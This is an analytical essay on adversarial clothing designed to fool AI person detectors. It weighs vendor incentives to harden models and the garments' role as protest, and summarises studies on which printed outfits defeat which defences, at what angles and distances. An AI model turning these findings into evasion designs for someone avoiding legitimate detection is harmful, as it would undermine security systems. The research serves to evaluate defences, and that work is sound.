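After a vendor trains on the designs it has seen, an evader can choose a different one. According to Athalye and colleagues, one successful attack is enough to show that a defence fails, while its designer has to show that no attack can succeed. *Position* (2025), a paper on certified defences, says that most defences are responses to specific attacks and do not usually resist other kinds.

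Adversarial training also has this weakness. According to Athalye and colleagues, a model trained only on images in which every pixel changes slightly gains limited protection against other kinds of change. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* lists the same limitation eight years later.

An evader can also change the size of a patch. Zhang and colleagues tested a defence that limits unusually strong signals inside the detector, which adversarial patches tend to produce. Against patches of the usual size, the defended detector's average precision (AP) stayed above 53%, compared with 37% for the undefended one. When the team made the patch 50% longer on each side and optimised it against the defended detector, the defence no longer helped. AP stayed above 60% when they enlarged a patch optimised against the undefended detector, so the larger size helped only an evader who could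 design for the defence.

Almost none of the enormous number of possible images would hide a person from a detector. The case for a lag depends on how many effective patterns differ enough from the vendor's training examples to get past the hardened model. If effective patterns share features, a vendor could train on a few dozen and gain some protection against the rest.

The evader's choice of new patterns is also limited, because a pattern has to defeat a model that the pattern's designer usually cannot test and that the vendor may not have trained yet. The pattern has to work on cloth at different distances and angles. Zheng and colleagues photographed 30 types of printed patch with a phone and found that the detector's average precision rose from 60% at the closest range to 85% at nine metres. The patches were hardest to defend against when they were within about 30 degrees of facing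 the camera.

A person crossing a square appears in many frames, often on more than one camera. If a garment hides its wearer in 75% of views, and the results in different views are independent, the chance of escaping detection across four views is 0.75⁴, or about 32%. The true chance would be higher because consecutive frames look alike, so their results are not independent. Still, an attack success rate measured frame by frame overstates the chance of crossing the square unnoticed, unless the software needs several detections before it logs someone.

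### Whether hardening is worth it to the vendor

Even a vendor that knows how to harden its model may decide not to. Adversarial training somewhat reduces accuracy on ordinary images, a trade-off that *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* calls persistent. If few people wear adversarial clothing, that loss could outweigh the benefit.

In an invented example, an operator's cameras film 100,000 people in ordinary clothes and 20 in adversarial clothing each day. The current model misses 5% of the first group and 75% of the second. Hardening the model would cut the miss rate for adversarial clothing to 5% but raise the rate for ordinary clothes to 5.5%.

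| People missed per day | Current model | Hardened model |
|---|---|---|
| In ordinary clothes | 5,000 | 5,500 |
| In adversarial clothing | 15 | 1 |
| Total | 5,015 | 5,501 |

The hardened model detects 14 more evaders but misses 500 more people in ordinary clothes. A customer comparing the two models on ordinary video would probably choose the current one.

More generally, let N be the number of people in ordinary clothes and W the number in adversarial clothing. Let c be the increase in the miss rate for the first group and d the decrease for the second. Hardening reduces the total number of missed people only if

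d × W > c × N

In the example, d is 0.7 and c is 0.005, so there would have to be more than 714 wearers a day, or about one passer-by in 140.

Older evidence suggests that many organisations did not see the threat as pressing. *Ares* (2022) cites a survey in which most organisations knew about adversarial examples but lacked tools to handle them, and one comment called the subject futuristic. Attitudes may have changed since, but a vendor would still need a commercial reason to collect garments, retrain the model and test it again.

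The calculation treats every missed person as equally important. That suits a shop counting its visitors, but police looking for a suspect may care much more about someone who is trying to avoid them. If missing an evader matters v times as much as missing anyone else, the condition becomes v × d × W > c × N. In the example, hardening is worthwhile once v exceeds about 36. An operator who thinks most wearers are artists or curious customers might set v lower than that, while one guarding a sensitive building might set it much higher.

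The operator could also ask for the hardened model only where evasion matters. Suppose that 10 of the 20 wearers pass one guarded entrance, along with 1,000 people in ordinary clothes. There, the hardened model finds seven more evaders and misses five more people in ordinary clothes. It is worth using at that entrance even if every missed person counts equally, although it would be a poor choice for the whole network.

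Another option is to run both models and log a person if either one finds them. As long as the current model keeps its threshold, this cannot increase the number of people missed. It does require more computing and produce more false detections, since each model adds its own. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues limited the extra computing by running their second model only on doubtful photos, but this method doesn't transfer directly to person detection, because a successful pattern may leave no box for the second model to check.

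It is also uncertain how much accuracy a hardened person detector loses. Zhang and colleagues tested detectors on computer-rendered people in random, non-adversarial patterns. The ordinary Faster R-CNN had an AP of 88.52%, and the adversarially trained version had 93.72%. Two other defences scored 89.05% and 89.21%, so none of the three reduced accuracy in this test. The adversarially trained model came from an earlier study, and other differences in its training may explain its lead. Rendered figures on background images are also easier to control than a crowded street. But if hardening doesn't reduce accuracy on a real street either, c is zero, and the vendor has only the cost of the work to weigh against even a handful of evaders.

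## The case that the garment is a public statement, and the objection that it marks its wearer

Some designers of adversarial clothing want people to notice the garment and ask what it is for. Retraining the surveillance model does not prevent that, so these designers would not count a vendor's successful update as a defeat.

Rachele Didero, who founded the Italian label Cap_able, says in Domus' *A fashion brand wants to make you invisible to AI surveillance systems* (2026) that she wants to stop society adopting surveillance technology uncritically and without regulation, not necessarily to block it. The clothes are meant "to make a problem visible, and to provoke a reaction". Her main complaint is about consent. In Cone Magazine's *Opacity Is a Right*, she points out that people can refuse cookies on a website, but in the street they may not know there is a camera. She admits that a garment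 "may not always protect the wearer's identity" but says its message will remain.

Nicole Scheller, co-founder of the Leipzig label Urban Privacy, gives protection and publicity more equal weight. She told Euronews, as The Week reports, that surveillance captures identity while fashion expresses it, and that her clothes can protect the wearer and raise awareness because they are so eye-catching. One of her products, a scarf with a QR code, is aimed at people with phones. Anyone who tries to photograph it gets a link to no-photos-pls.com, according to Antena 3's *Există haine care te fac „invizibil” pentru camerele cu inteligență artificială*.

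Simon Weckert's argument depends more on the pattern working. Reuter (2026), in *Künstler verwirrt KI-Überwachung mit Hypnose-Shirt*, quotes him asking how much trust a surveillance system deserves if a piece of cloth can disable it. The shirt did work on a version of YOLO, and anyone who keeps a copy of that version can repeat the result. This shows that this kind of software can fail, but not that Berlin's does. Weckert complains on his website of secrecy about who made the Berlin system, which would make it hard for him to test.

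A T-shirt with a slogan would cost less, make the same complaint, and give nobody false hope of hiding. The adversarial pattern also serves as a demonstration, because someone who sees the detection box around a person vanish from a screen learns what the software does and that it can fail.

There is little evidence that wearing such clothing as a public statement changes policy. *Countersurveillance Aesthetic*, an academic essay, predicts that it will help improve data regulation through collective action and social movements. In July 2026, while the clothes were in the news, Germany changed its federal police law to allow real-time face recognition at railway stations in situations of particular risk, according to Bluewin's *These clothes are meant to protect us from total surveillance*. One law doesn't settle whether the clothes affect policy, since nobody can say what would have happened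 without them.

### The market in 2026

Some of these garments now cost about as much as ordinary streetwear. Digital Trends lists Urban Privacy T-shirts from €35 and hoodies from €65, but Cap_able's knitted crop tops start at €560. Weckert's shirt costs $77, according to NDTV's *German Designer Creates $77 Shirt That Tricks AI Into Ignoring You*. The noRecognition project is selling clothes through crowdfunding, and Fast Company Middle East reports its claim that the patterns scramble 11 computer vision models.

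The few available sales figures are small. Early on, Cap_able told Business Insider that it had sold about 70 items. Yelo Pomelo, an Etsy seller, reported 3,400 sales in six years, but not all of those products were meant to confuse cameras. Nick Tidball, co-founder of the clothing brand Vollebak, thinks one celebrity wearing such clothes at a high-profile event could make them popular. Vollebak doesn't currently make them (Yaacov, 2026, *Can fashion beat facial recognition*).

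Jennifer Bell of the Nottingham School of Art & Design is more doubtful. She told the Guardian that "none of these products are tried and tested" and that many surveillance systems can cope with a little resistance. Schneier (2026) quotes her in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* and worries that the clothes are mostly security theatre, which makes people feel safer without protecting them. He adds that even a good test wouldn't show whether the clothes will work against the next version of the software. Bell still values the clothes as a visible sign of resistance.

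Outsiders have done at least one small test. For Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review*, a reporter set up an Imou home security camera to alert her phone when it detected a person, then walked past it wearing several products. All the garments from AntiAI Clothing and all four products from Yelo Pomelo kept the camera from detecting her. The garments failed against a second program that detected human body poses. The test supports the claim that some products on sale can hide a wearer from a real consumer camera. But it involved one person and one home camera, so it is weak evidence about a police network, and the second result shows that a different kind of software can easily defeat the same clothes.

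Buyers also hear conflicting claims about protection. A university project page at HTWK Leipzig says Urban Privacy's collection gives wearers back control over their privacy and that its first prototypes passed practical tests. Daniel Preuß, the label's other designer, concedes in ShinyShiny's *Rise of 'AI camouflage'* (2026) that a design may not give complete security and stresses its value for public debate. Defending a garment as mainly a statement is fair only if buyers know that is its main purpose.

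This matters most at protests, where Didero imagines people wearing Cap_able's cheaper printed T-shirt. She told Cone Magazine that she feels a responsibility because of reports that Hungary used face recognition to target people at Budapest Pride. But the company tests its clothes on YOLO, an object detector, so a marcher who relied on the T-shirt to defeat face recognition could be seriously mistaken.

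### How a garment can mark its wearer

A loud pattern may hide its wearer from software while making them easier for people to spot. A reader commenting on Schneier's post compared it to wearing full camouflage in a Walmart, where everyone can still see the wearer and now knows whom to look for. CV Dazzle make-up had the same drawback. A reporter who tried on a Cap_able prototype for the Mozilla Foundation expected it to attract attention from people in public, but not from AI.

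Whether this leaves the wearer worse off than plain clothes depends on how much harm each kind of attention does. In an invented example, a detector logs 95% of people in plain clothes and 25% of those in a patterned garment, so the garment cuts the chance of being logged by 70 percentage points. Suppose it also raises the chance that somebody singles the wearer out by 5 points. The garment is then worth wearing, as protection, only if

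0.70 × harm of being logged > 0.05 × harm of being singled out

The garment benefits its wearer as long as being singled out is less than 14 times as bad as being logged. In a square where the software logs thousands of people a day, one more entry may do almost no harm, while a police stop could ruin someone's afternoon or worse. If the vendor then hardens the model, the garment prevents almost no logging but the expected harm from being singled out stays the same, so the wearer would be better off in ordinary clothes.

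A guard can single out the wearer without any software, either at a door or while watching a screen. But plenty of people wear loud clothes, so the guard has to know what the pattern is for. The designers' two aims conflict here, because publicity that helps the public recognise the clothes also helps guards recognise them. Some designs are easier to overlook. Weckert's button-down, which Koebler calls flowery, could probably pass for a holiday shirt, while a hoodie covered in faces stands out more.

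Software could also detect the garment and raise an alert. A vendor that has a published design can train a model to recognize it like any other object, and the print that once hid the wearer then exposes them. The alert can reach a guard within seconds, even from a camera that nobody is watching. Its usefulness depends largely on how often it is wrong.

An investigator searching recordings later needs only a description of the garment, perhaps from a witness. A search for a rare print might return one person, whereas a search for a black jacket might return hundreds. The investigator could then follow the print from camera to camera until one shows the wearer's face clearly. Small production runs add to the risk. Cap_able's July 2025 presale of its printed T-shirt covered only 100 pieces, so anyone who obtained the order records would have a short list of names.

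### How many alarms would be false

Suppose that 1 passer-by in 100,000 wears an adversarial garment, that the software detects every wearer, and that it wrongly raises an alarm for 1 in 1,000 of everyone else. Among 100,000 people, it raises one true alarm and about 100 false ones, so a guard who responds to an alarm has about a 1% chance of finding a wearer. If each check takes two minutes, the guard spends more than three hours finding one wearer, who may be harmless.

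In general, let w be the share of passers-by who wear the garment, t the share of wearers the software spots, and f the false-alarm rate among everyone else. Then

share of alarms that are correct = t × w / (t × w + f × (1 − w))

The table uses the same invented crowd of 100,000 people and again assumes that the software spots every wearer.

| Share wearing the garment | False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
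|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.1 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 99 | 91% |

While the garment remains this rare, the false-alarm rate has to fall a hundredfold before even half the alarms are correct. A vendor looking for one exact print may come much closer to that reduction than one looking for anything that resembles an adversarial pattern, because many passers-by wear busy prints. Extra cameras add more false alarms. If each person passes ten cameras, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, about 1% of people in ordinary clothes will set one off, or about 1,000 false alarms in this crowd.

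False alarms protect the wearer much less from an investigator searching recordings. Suppose a witness saw the garment in a square between two and three o'clock, when 2,000 people passed through. At the same false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, a search of that hour's footage returns the wearer and about two other people, and anyone can compare three pictures in a minute. Software that would be useless for live alerts could therefore work well for searching recordings, which makes the later search the most serious of these risks for a wearer someone has reason to look for.

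### Police stops and bans

Trying to avoid a camera can bring more trouble than walking past it. In January 2019, a man in London covered his face as he walked past live face recognition cameras, and police surrounded him and fined him for disturbing public order, according to Cone Magazine. They were reacting to a covered face, so the case doesn't show how they would treat someone in a patterned jumper. Didero says part of her challenge was to make physical protection that is also legal.

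A law against covering the face would not apply to a shirt that leaves the face bare, but a law against clothing meant to prevent identification might. Germany's federal assembly law is closer to the second kind, because it forbids attending a demonstration in an outfit that is suited to preventing identification and intended to do so. A wearer could argue that any police officer can still see their face, and a prosecutor could reply that the maker advertised the shirt as a defence against recognition. The wearer seems to have the better argument, at least if the shirt only affects person detection, since failing to detect a person is different from failing to identify them.

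Legislators could also write a new ban. Tidball told the Guardian that if such clothing proved effective, the issue could quickly become political and the clothes could be banned. This is speculation, but it suggests a difficulty for designers, since a government has little reason to ban a garment that works only as a statement and much more reason to ban one that reliably hides people from police software.

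### Less conspicuous patterns and wider use

One reply to the objection is to make the pattern look ordinary, as Hu, Chu and colleagues did with their camouflage clothes. A guard would have little reason to notice them, and an investigator's search might return everyone in camouflage trousers. If 1 passer-by in 200 wore ordinary camouflage and the software could not tell it from the adversarial kind, it would raise about 500 false alarms in a crowd of 100,000.

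However, the software might learn to tell adversarial camouflage from ordinary camouflage. Random camouflage did not fool Faster R-CNN, so the adversarial version must differ in ways that affect a model, even if people overlook them. An ordinary-looking pattern suits someone who wants to go unnoticed. It makes a poor protest, because nobody will ask about it, and Didero and Scheller want their clothes to be seen.

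Another reply is that the clothes would stop marking anyone if enough people wore them. Didero hopes to bring prices down, and Domus concludes that only wider adoption can make the clothes a viable option for everyone. In the table, when 1 person in 100 wears the design, most alarms are correct, but the guard has 1,099 of them to check, which takes more than 36 hours at two minutes each. If the operator is looking for one particular wearer, the other 999 make that person harder to find.

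That cover comes from many people dressing alike, which doesn't require an adversarial pattern. Clive Robinson, another reader commenting on Schneier's post, writes that street gangs already achieve it by swapping loose clothes and wearing near-identical puffer jackets. Plain jackets are also cheap and hard to ban.

Current sales are far too low to provide cover in a whole city. In a city of 3.5 million people, 1 in 1,000 would mean 3,500 people wearing the design on the same day, slightly more than Yelo Pomelo's total sales over six years. Wider use would also give vendors a stronger reason to respond. In the earlier invented example, hardening the model became worthwhile for the vendor at about 1 wearer in 140 passers-by, so the vendor would retrain at 1 in 100, the level that gives good cover in the table. Similarly, Reuter recalls that recognition systems had trouble with masked faces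 at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic and then got steadily better at them.

A protest can reach a high concentration with far fewer garments. If 200 of 5,000 marchers, or 1 in 25, wear the same shirt, it no longer singles out any of them within the march. They lose this cover when they separate, because on the way home each of them may be the only person in the station wearing the shirt.

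## Whether training on known patterns protects against new ones

A vendor responding to a patterned garment would probably start by adding pictures of it to the detector's training data. How much this helps against the next garment depends on whether the detector learns to ignore that particular print or to find people whatever they are wearing. Adversarial training aims to teach the second.

### The search inside the training

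Ordinary training adjusts a detector's weights to lower its loss, a number that measures how far its boxes and scores are from the correct ones. Adversarial training does the same on images that an attack has altered. If θ is the set of weights, x a training image, y the correct boxes and δ the alteration, the goal is

min over θ of the average over x of [ max over δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The part in brackets is the inner search for a harmful pattern. The program keeps the weights fixed and calculates how each pixel it may alter affects the loss. It then changes those pixels slightly to raise the loss, cutting back any change that exceeds a set limit. It usually repeats these steps several times. In the outer update, the program runs the detector on the altered image and adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. It has to search again for the next images because the earlier alterations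 may no longer fool the changed detector.

In the garment game, the formula corresponds to the operator moving first, since the attack is always the worst one for the current model. If training could make that worst case harmless, the evader would gain nothing from seeing the model before designing a garment. In practice, the search finds a harmful pattern that may not be the worst one, and it covers only the kinds of alteration the vendor has allowed. A detector trained on faint noise across the whole picture may still miss someone with a bright square on their chest.

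The search also slows training, because each step requires one run forward through the network and one run back. With ten steps per update, the program makes 11 pairs of runs where ordinary training makes one, so a job that normally takes a day would take about 11 days. A shortcut called free adversarial training uses the same pair of runs to adjust both the pixels and the weights. It trains on each batch of images several times in a row, so that the attack can build up, and makes correspondingly fewer passes through the whole collection. Training then takes about as long as it ordinarily would.

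### Published patches and fresh attacks

A vendor could train a detector on a fixed collection of published patches instead of searching for new ones. Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse, in *Defending Object Detection Networks Against Adversarial Patch Attacks*, do not count this as true adversarial training, because the patches do not change as the detector changes. Their method, an early one for detectors, alternated between training a generator network to produce harmful patches and training the detector to resist them.

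The researchers' patches made detectors report objects that were not there, so the results apply only indirectly to clothes that hide people. The results are still useful because the researchers tested patches made before and after the hardening. The table gives Faster R-CNN's average precision (AP), averaged over ten object types.

| Patches in the test images | Ordinary detector | Hardened detector |
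|---|---|---|
| None | 41.79% | 41.38% |
| Random noise | 35.11% | 36.39% |
| Optimised against the ordinary detector | 3.86% | 33.06% |
| The same, in a style closer to natural images | 4.75% | 9.71% |
| Optimised against the detector being tested | 3.86% | 5.63% |

The hardened detector handled most of the old patches almost as well as random noise, and it lost very little accuracy on ordinary images. It did much worse on old patches in the more natural style. Gittings and colleagues think the generator had not produced anything similar enough for the detector to learn from. Patches made after the hardening worked nearly as well as earlier ones had on the ordinary detector. Training on freshly generated patches therefore did not give broad protection in this case, probably because those patches were not varied enough.

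A vendor that generates its own training patches could easily have the same problem. According to *IPG* (2025), a paper on producing more varied patches for adversarial training, ordinary optimisation tends to arrive at similar designs each time. This would also help the vendor, because clothing designers working against the same model would tend to find patterns like those already used in training. That advantage would last only until the vendor changed the model and the designers' searches led to different patterns.

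Training on a broad, fixed collection of patches can help against unfamiliar ones, though unevenly. Zheng and colleagues retrained three patch-detection programs on 56,400 pictures, then tested a person detector on pictures each program had cleaned up. The detector's average precision (AP) was between 71% and 86% on kinds of patch in the training collection, and between 22% and 73% on two kinds left out of it. Against one of the omitted kinds, retraining raised AP from 4% to 71% with the program SAC but only from 18% to 22% with another, Ad-YOLO. The researchers warn that training on a narrow range of patches can make such programs fail on others. These programs find patches rather than people, so a retrained person detector might respond differently.

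### The defensive frame

Yu, Lee and colleagues at KAIST in South Korea left the detector unchanged and added a patterned border around every image before the detector processed it (*Defending Person Detection Against Adversarial Patch Attack by using Universal Defensive Frame*, 2022). They alternated between optimising a hostile patch to lower the detector's scores for people and optimising the border to bring the detector's output back towards what it had been without the patch. The finished border was the same for every image, so the operator did not have to retrain anything.

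On YOLOv2, patches made with the 2019 method of Thys and colleagues reduced average precision (AP) to 18.80%, and adding the border to the images raised it to 51.96%. When Yu and colleagues optimised new patches against images that already had the border, AP was 44.49%, so most of the gain remained. The border lowered AP by less than one percentage point on ordinary images. On Faster R-CNN, AP was 59.41% with the border and the new patches, compared with 49.21% with the older patches and no border.

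These results did not hold up well when Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, adapted the published code and attacked the border on Faster R-CNN again. The detector's AP under attack was 19.3% with the border and 37.3% without any defence. The border also reduced AP on ordinary photos from 96.2% to 69.1%. The two teams used different set-ups, which may account for part of the gap between their results, but a vendor would want to know why the border made detection worse before relying on it.

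### PBCAT

Li and colleagues designed a training method, patch-based composite adversarial training (PBCAT), to protect detectors against adversarial clothing as well as patches. It trains detectors on images altered in two ways at once, strongly on parts of each object and faintly over the whole image.

For each object in a training picture, there is a 50% chance that the program adds a patch. It picks a square near the middle of the object's box, with sides about 28% as long as the box's diagonal. The exact position varies at random, because the detector could otherwise learn to work out the edges of the box from the position of the patch. The program divides the square into 64 smaller ones and calculates how strongly the pixels in each affect the loss. It keeps the 32 with the strongest effect, where pixels may change by up to a quarter of the full brightness range. Everywhere in the picture,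 pixels may also change by up to 1.6% of that range, which is too little for a person to notice. The complete alteration is

δ = strong changes in the 32 chosen squares + faint changes over the whole image

The program then uses the free method described earlier. It updates the weights and both kinds of alteration from a single forward and backward pass through the network, and it uses each batch of pictures eight times in a row.

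Training on larger patches can make a detector worse at handling a garment that covers the whole body. When Li and colleagues doubled the side length of the square training patch, the detector's AP against a clothing texture fell from 50.8% to 24.6%. They suspect that a large, strong patch destroys so much of the object that the detector has too little left to learn from. Faint changes can cover the whole body and still leave enough of it visible for the detector to learn from.

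The training pictures were 118,287 ordinary photos of 80 kinds of object, and the alterations looked nothing like printed clothes, so the tests on clothing measure protection against a kind of pattern that the detector had never seen. Li and colleagues used three attacks, each optimised with full access to the detector under test: patches made with the 2019 method, the repeating texture of Hu, Huang and colleagues, and the camouflage of Hu, Chu and colleagues. The clothes were computer renderings on photographs of real places. The table gives AP for Faster R-CNN.

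| Training | Ordinary photos | Patch | Repeating texture | Camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Faint changes only | 95.9% | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| PBCAT | 95.4% | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

None of the ten defences without adversarial training scored above 6% against either clothing pattern. PBCAT did clearly better, with an AP of about 60%, even though the attacker acted after the defence was in place. But the same detector reached 92.5% on rendered people without an attack, so someone with access to the model could still make clothes that seriously disrupt it.

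Training on patches alone gave almost no protection against adversarial clothing. Average precision was 1.6% against the repeating texture and 0.8% against the camouflage. Adding the faint changes raised these figures to 24.9% and 19.5%, and choosing the most sensitive small squares instead of a whole square patch raised them to 63.3% and 56.4%. The main comparison reports 60.2% rather than 63.3%. A vendor that trained only on published patches might therefore be no better protected against new clothing designs.

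### What PBCAT costs and where it falls short

Accuracy on ordinary photos fell by only 0.8 percentage points. Training Faster R-CNN took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for training on faint changes alone. A vendor could do that over a weekend, so computing time is unlikely to be the main cause of a long response lag.

Those 44 hours do not include the earlier adversarial training of PBCAT's backbone (the part of the network that extracts features from the image) on a large collection of photos. Li and colleagues left out the YOLO family because nobody had published such a backbone for it. Weckert and Cap_able both tested their clothes on YOLO detectors, so the best training result does not cover the software that some current garments target.

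Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, trained YOLOv8 against faint changes to images. They found a severe trade-off between accuracy and robustness with its usual backbone, so they replaced it with the one used in Faster R-CNN. Even then, the trained YOLOv8 had an AP of only 66.25% on ordinary photos of pedestrians, compared with 95.96% for the adversarially trained Faster R-CNN. A vendor whose product runs on YOLO might therefore lose far more accuracy than the PBCAT results suggest.

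The protection also varied between detectors. On FCOS, a single-stage detector, PBCAT reached 55.1% AP against the repeating texture and 26.0% against the camouflage. On DN-DETR, the figures were 16.8% and 56.8%. A small change to the method, keeping 70% of the small squares instead of half, reduced AP against the texture on Faster R-CNN from 60.2% to 19.0%. Li and colleagues compared these settings on the same attacks they used for their reported results, so protection against another kind of garment could well be lower.

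They also ran the detector on four videos of people in real printed clothes, which the designers of the texture and the camouflage had supplied. The ordinary Faster R-CNN often missed the wearers, but the PBCAT version found them in most frames. The paper gives no success rate for this test.

### One outfit against nine defences

Zhang and colleagues ran the most informative experiment with real clothes. They printed four outfits, each a shirt and trousers. They optimised one against the ordinary Faster R-CNN, one against an adversarially trained version, and one against a version with a defence called FNC, which limits unusually strong signals inside the detector. They optimised the fourth against all three at once.

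Two actors turned in circles about four metres from a camera while the team took frames at regular intervals. The team ran these frames through the ordinary detector and nine defended ones, all at a threshold of 0.5. The defences were adversarial training, FNC, the defensive frame, APE (which also limits internal signals), and five that try to find the pattern in the image and suppress it. The table gives attack success rates (ASR), so lower figures are better for the operator.

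| Defence on Faster R-CNN | Outfit made for the ordinary detector | Outfit made for the adversarially trained detector | Outfit made for FNC | Outfit made for all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.09% | 67.97% | 78.12% | 96.09% |
| Adversarial training | 5.47% | 76.56% | 7.81% | 64.84% |
| FNC | 95.31% | 46.88% | 99.22% | 98.44% |
| APE | 92.19% | 65.62% | 75.00% | 94.53% |
| Defensive frame | 72.66% | 71.09% | 33.59% | 81.25% |
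| LGS | 28.12% | 78.91% | 13.28% | 82.81% |
| IDBD | 25.00% | 50.78% | 56.25% | 69.53% |
| SAC | 96.09% | 67.97% | 78.12% | 96.09% |
| Jedi | 78.91% | 83.59% | 96.88% | 87.50% |
| NAPGuard | 96.09% | 67.97% | 78.12% | 96.09% |

The outfit made for the ordinary detector is a non-adaptive attack on the other detectors, like a shirt printed before the vendor's update. Every percentage in the table is a multiple of 1/128, so the team probably scored 128 frames per outfit. If so, the adversarially trained detector missed the wearer of this outfit in only 7 frames.

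That detector had never been trained on the outfit, or on any patch or garment. An earlier study had trained it to resist faint image changes of at most 4/255, or 1.6%, of the brightness range. This is better for the operator than if the detector had succeeded by training on pictures of the shirt, because a vendor that had already installed the model would have no response lag for this outfit.

Zhang, Chang and colleagues found the same result with other clothes. They used footage of three actors, indoors and outdoors, wearing the repeating texture and the camouflage that designers had optimised against the ordinary Faster R-CNN. On 192 frames for each pattern, the ordinary detector had an AP of 0.23% for the texture and 5.94% for the camouflage. An adversarially trained version scored 99.01% and 100%, respectively.

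Defending after the design was known did not always help. Six of the nine defences still missed the wearer of the old outfit in more than 70% of frames. SAC and NAPGuard produced the same results as no defence for all four outfits. An operator who installed either one could wrongly believe that the cameras now handled adversarial clothing, when they would detect a person in the old outfit no better than before.

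Each remaining outfit is an adaptive attack on at least one hardened model. The one made for the adversarially trained detector succeeded in 76.56% of frames against it but only 67.97% against the ordinary detector, so a designer who guessed wrong about the hardening would have a less effective outfit. The outfit made for all three detectors avoided most of this trade-off. Its success rate stayed at 96.09% against the ordinary detector and was at least 64.84% against every defence.

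Seven of those nine defences were not used to design the combined outfit, although they share the same underlying detector. Two of the seven, LGS and IDBD, had resisted the old outfit fairly well, but the combined outfit defeated them in 82.81% and 69.53% of frames. An evader may therefore not need to know exactly which defence an operator uses. However, the designers needed two hardened models to work with, and these results don't show whether an evader could obtain one.

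### What the order of moves was worth

The table also provides real numbers for the garment game. If the evader must first choose one of the four outfits and the operator can then choose any of the ten detectors, the evader should choose the combined outfit, because its lowest success rate is 64.84%. If the operator chooses first, the best choice is IDBD, whose highest miss rate across the four outfits is 69.53%. Moving last therefore improves either side's result by less than five percentage points.

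All ten detectors existed before the combined outfit did. An operator responding to the outfit could photograph it and train an eleventh detector on the images, but Zhang and colleagues did not test one. They also did not include PBCAT. Their results show that one outfit can beat many existing defences, but not how long it would keep doing so.

The sample was also small, with two actors aged 22 and 28, both at least 178 centimetres tall. Frames of the same person turning in the same clothes are closely related, so 128 frames provide much less evidence than 128 people would. The gap between 5.47% and 76.56% is unlikely to be an accident of filming, but the smaller differences between defences might change with other actors. The detectors were research models using 416 by 416 pixel images, while a commercial system may use larger images or combine several frames.

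Nearly all the evidence on clothing also comes from one group. Xiaolin Hu of Tsinghua University is an author of the papers that introduced the repeating texture, the camouflage and PBCAT, and of both studies that tested adversarially trained detectors on film. Because the group made the clothes, it knows how to attack a detector properly, which many designers of defences do not. Replication by another laboratory with its own garments would still be useful.

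### Size, angle and distance

The outfit experiment grew out of the finding that FNC stopped helping once a patch was 50% longer on each side and optimised against the defence. Zhang and colleagues kept the patch at 300 by 300 pixels whatever its printed size, so a larger patch did not give the optimiser more pixels to work with. The larger patch therefore seems to have succeeded because it covered more of the body. A shirt and trousers cover much more of the body than any of these patches and look less odd than a very large board.

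The area a pattern covers also affects how well adversarial training protects a detector. In tests by Zhang, Chang and colleagues, the Faster R-CNN trained on faint changes had an AP of 55.46% against patches made with the 2019 method, but 9.59% against larger patches designed for T-shirts. They optimised both kinds of patch against the trained detector. Its AP against the repeating texture was 29.08%, higher than against the T-shirt patches, even though the texture covered all of the clothing. Size is therefore only part of the explanation. Restrictions on the pattern also matter, since the texture had to work as a repeating tile, which left its designers less freedom.

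PBCAT's results may be too favourable, because the clothing patterns in Li and colleagues' tests had to repeat or resemble camouflage. Zhang and colleagues optimised a pattern without either restriction against a detector trained on faint changes, and the detector's AP in rendered images fell to 5.97%. In Li and colleagues' comparison, a detector trained in much the same way kept an AP of 30.5% against the repeating texture and 39.6% against the camouflage. An unrestricted pattern would probably have reduced PBCAT's score too.

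Camera angle affected all the defences, and most worked best when the wearer stood side-on. From directly in front, the combined outfit succeeded in more than 80% of frames against every defence. A camera at the end of a corridor, which films people head-on, would therefore do worse than these averages suggest. A camera that people walk past has a better chance, because it films them from the side at least briefly.

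As the wearer moved away, the combined outfit became less successful against most defences. Against LGS and the defensive frame, its success dropped sharply beyond six metres. Adversarial training was an exception and did worse at longer range. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the trained model is poor at detecting small objects in general. If so, this weakness may not show up in tests on large, clear figures. Many people appear small in a street camera's picture, so an adversarially trained detector might miss more of them even if nobody is wearing adversarial clothing.

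### Retraining on the pattern that won

The experiment most relevant to a vendor would retrain the adversarially trained detector on the combined outfit, then test it against both that outfit and a newly designed one. The nearest equivalent uses patches. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) describes repeated rounds of optimising new patches against the current detector and then training the detector on them. In some runs the training used only the latest patches, and in others it also included all the earlier ones.

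Retraining made the detectors better at handling patches from earlier rounds, as an operator who updates last would hope. However, patches from later rounds degraded detection much more on average than those from the first. Designing against a hardened detector seems to have produced stronger patterns. If clothing behaves the same way, each update would defeat more of the shirts people already own, but anyone able to design against the newest model could make a shirt that is harder to stop than the last one.

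## Whether finding and erasing the pattern works

Patch detection finds the pattern and masks it before the person detector runs. It can work with any person detector, and the vendor can update it separately. To succeed, it has to find a pattern it may not have seen before and leave enough of the person visible for the detector to recognise.

### A signature of known patches

The quickest approach relies on a signature, a measurable trait that known patches share. Liang, Li and Huang (2021), in *We Can Always Catch You*, found one in patches made with the 2019 method of Thys and colleagues. They used Grad-CAM, which scores each pixel by how much it contributes to a model's answer. The patch pixels often supported the answer "person" more than any others in the image, although the researchers had expected the pixels of a patch that hides people to count against it. These patches work by lowering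 a different score, for whether a box holds any object. For 50.3% of patch pixels, a change that lowers this score raises the pixel's contribution to "person", compared with 7.93% of ordinary pixels.

The defence greys out the 15% of pixels with the highest Grad-CAM scores, then runs the detector. In one example, the detector found the person only when the defence greyed out between 10% and 30% of the pixels.

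Liang and colleagues tested the filter on 50 images with patches and 50 without. YOLO alone missed every person with a patch. With the filter, it found 46 of them and still found everyone in the ordinary images. Filtering took about 85 milliseconds per image.

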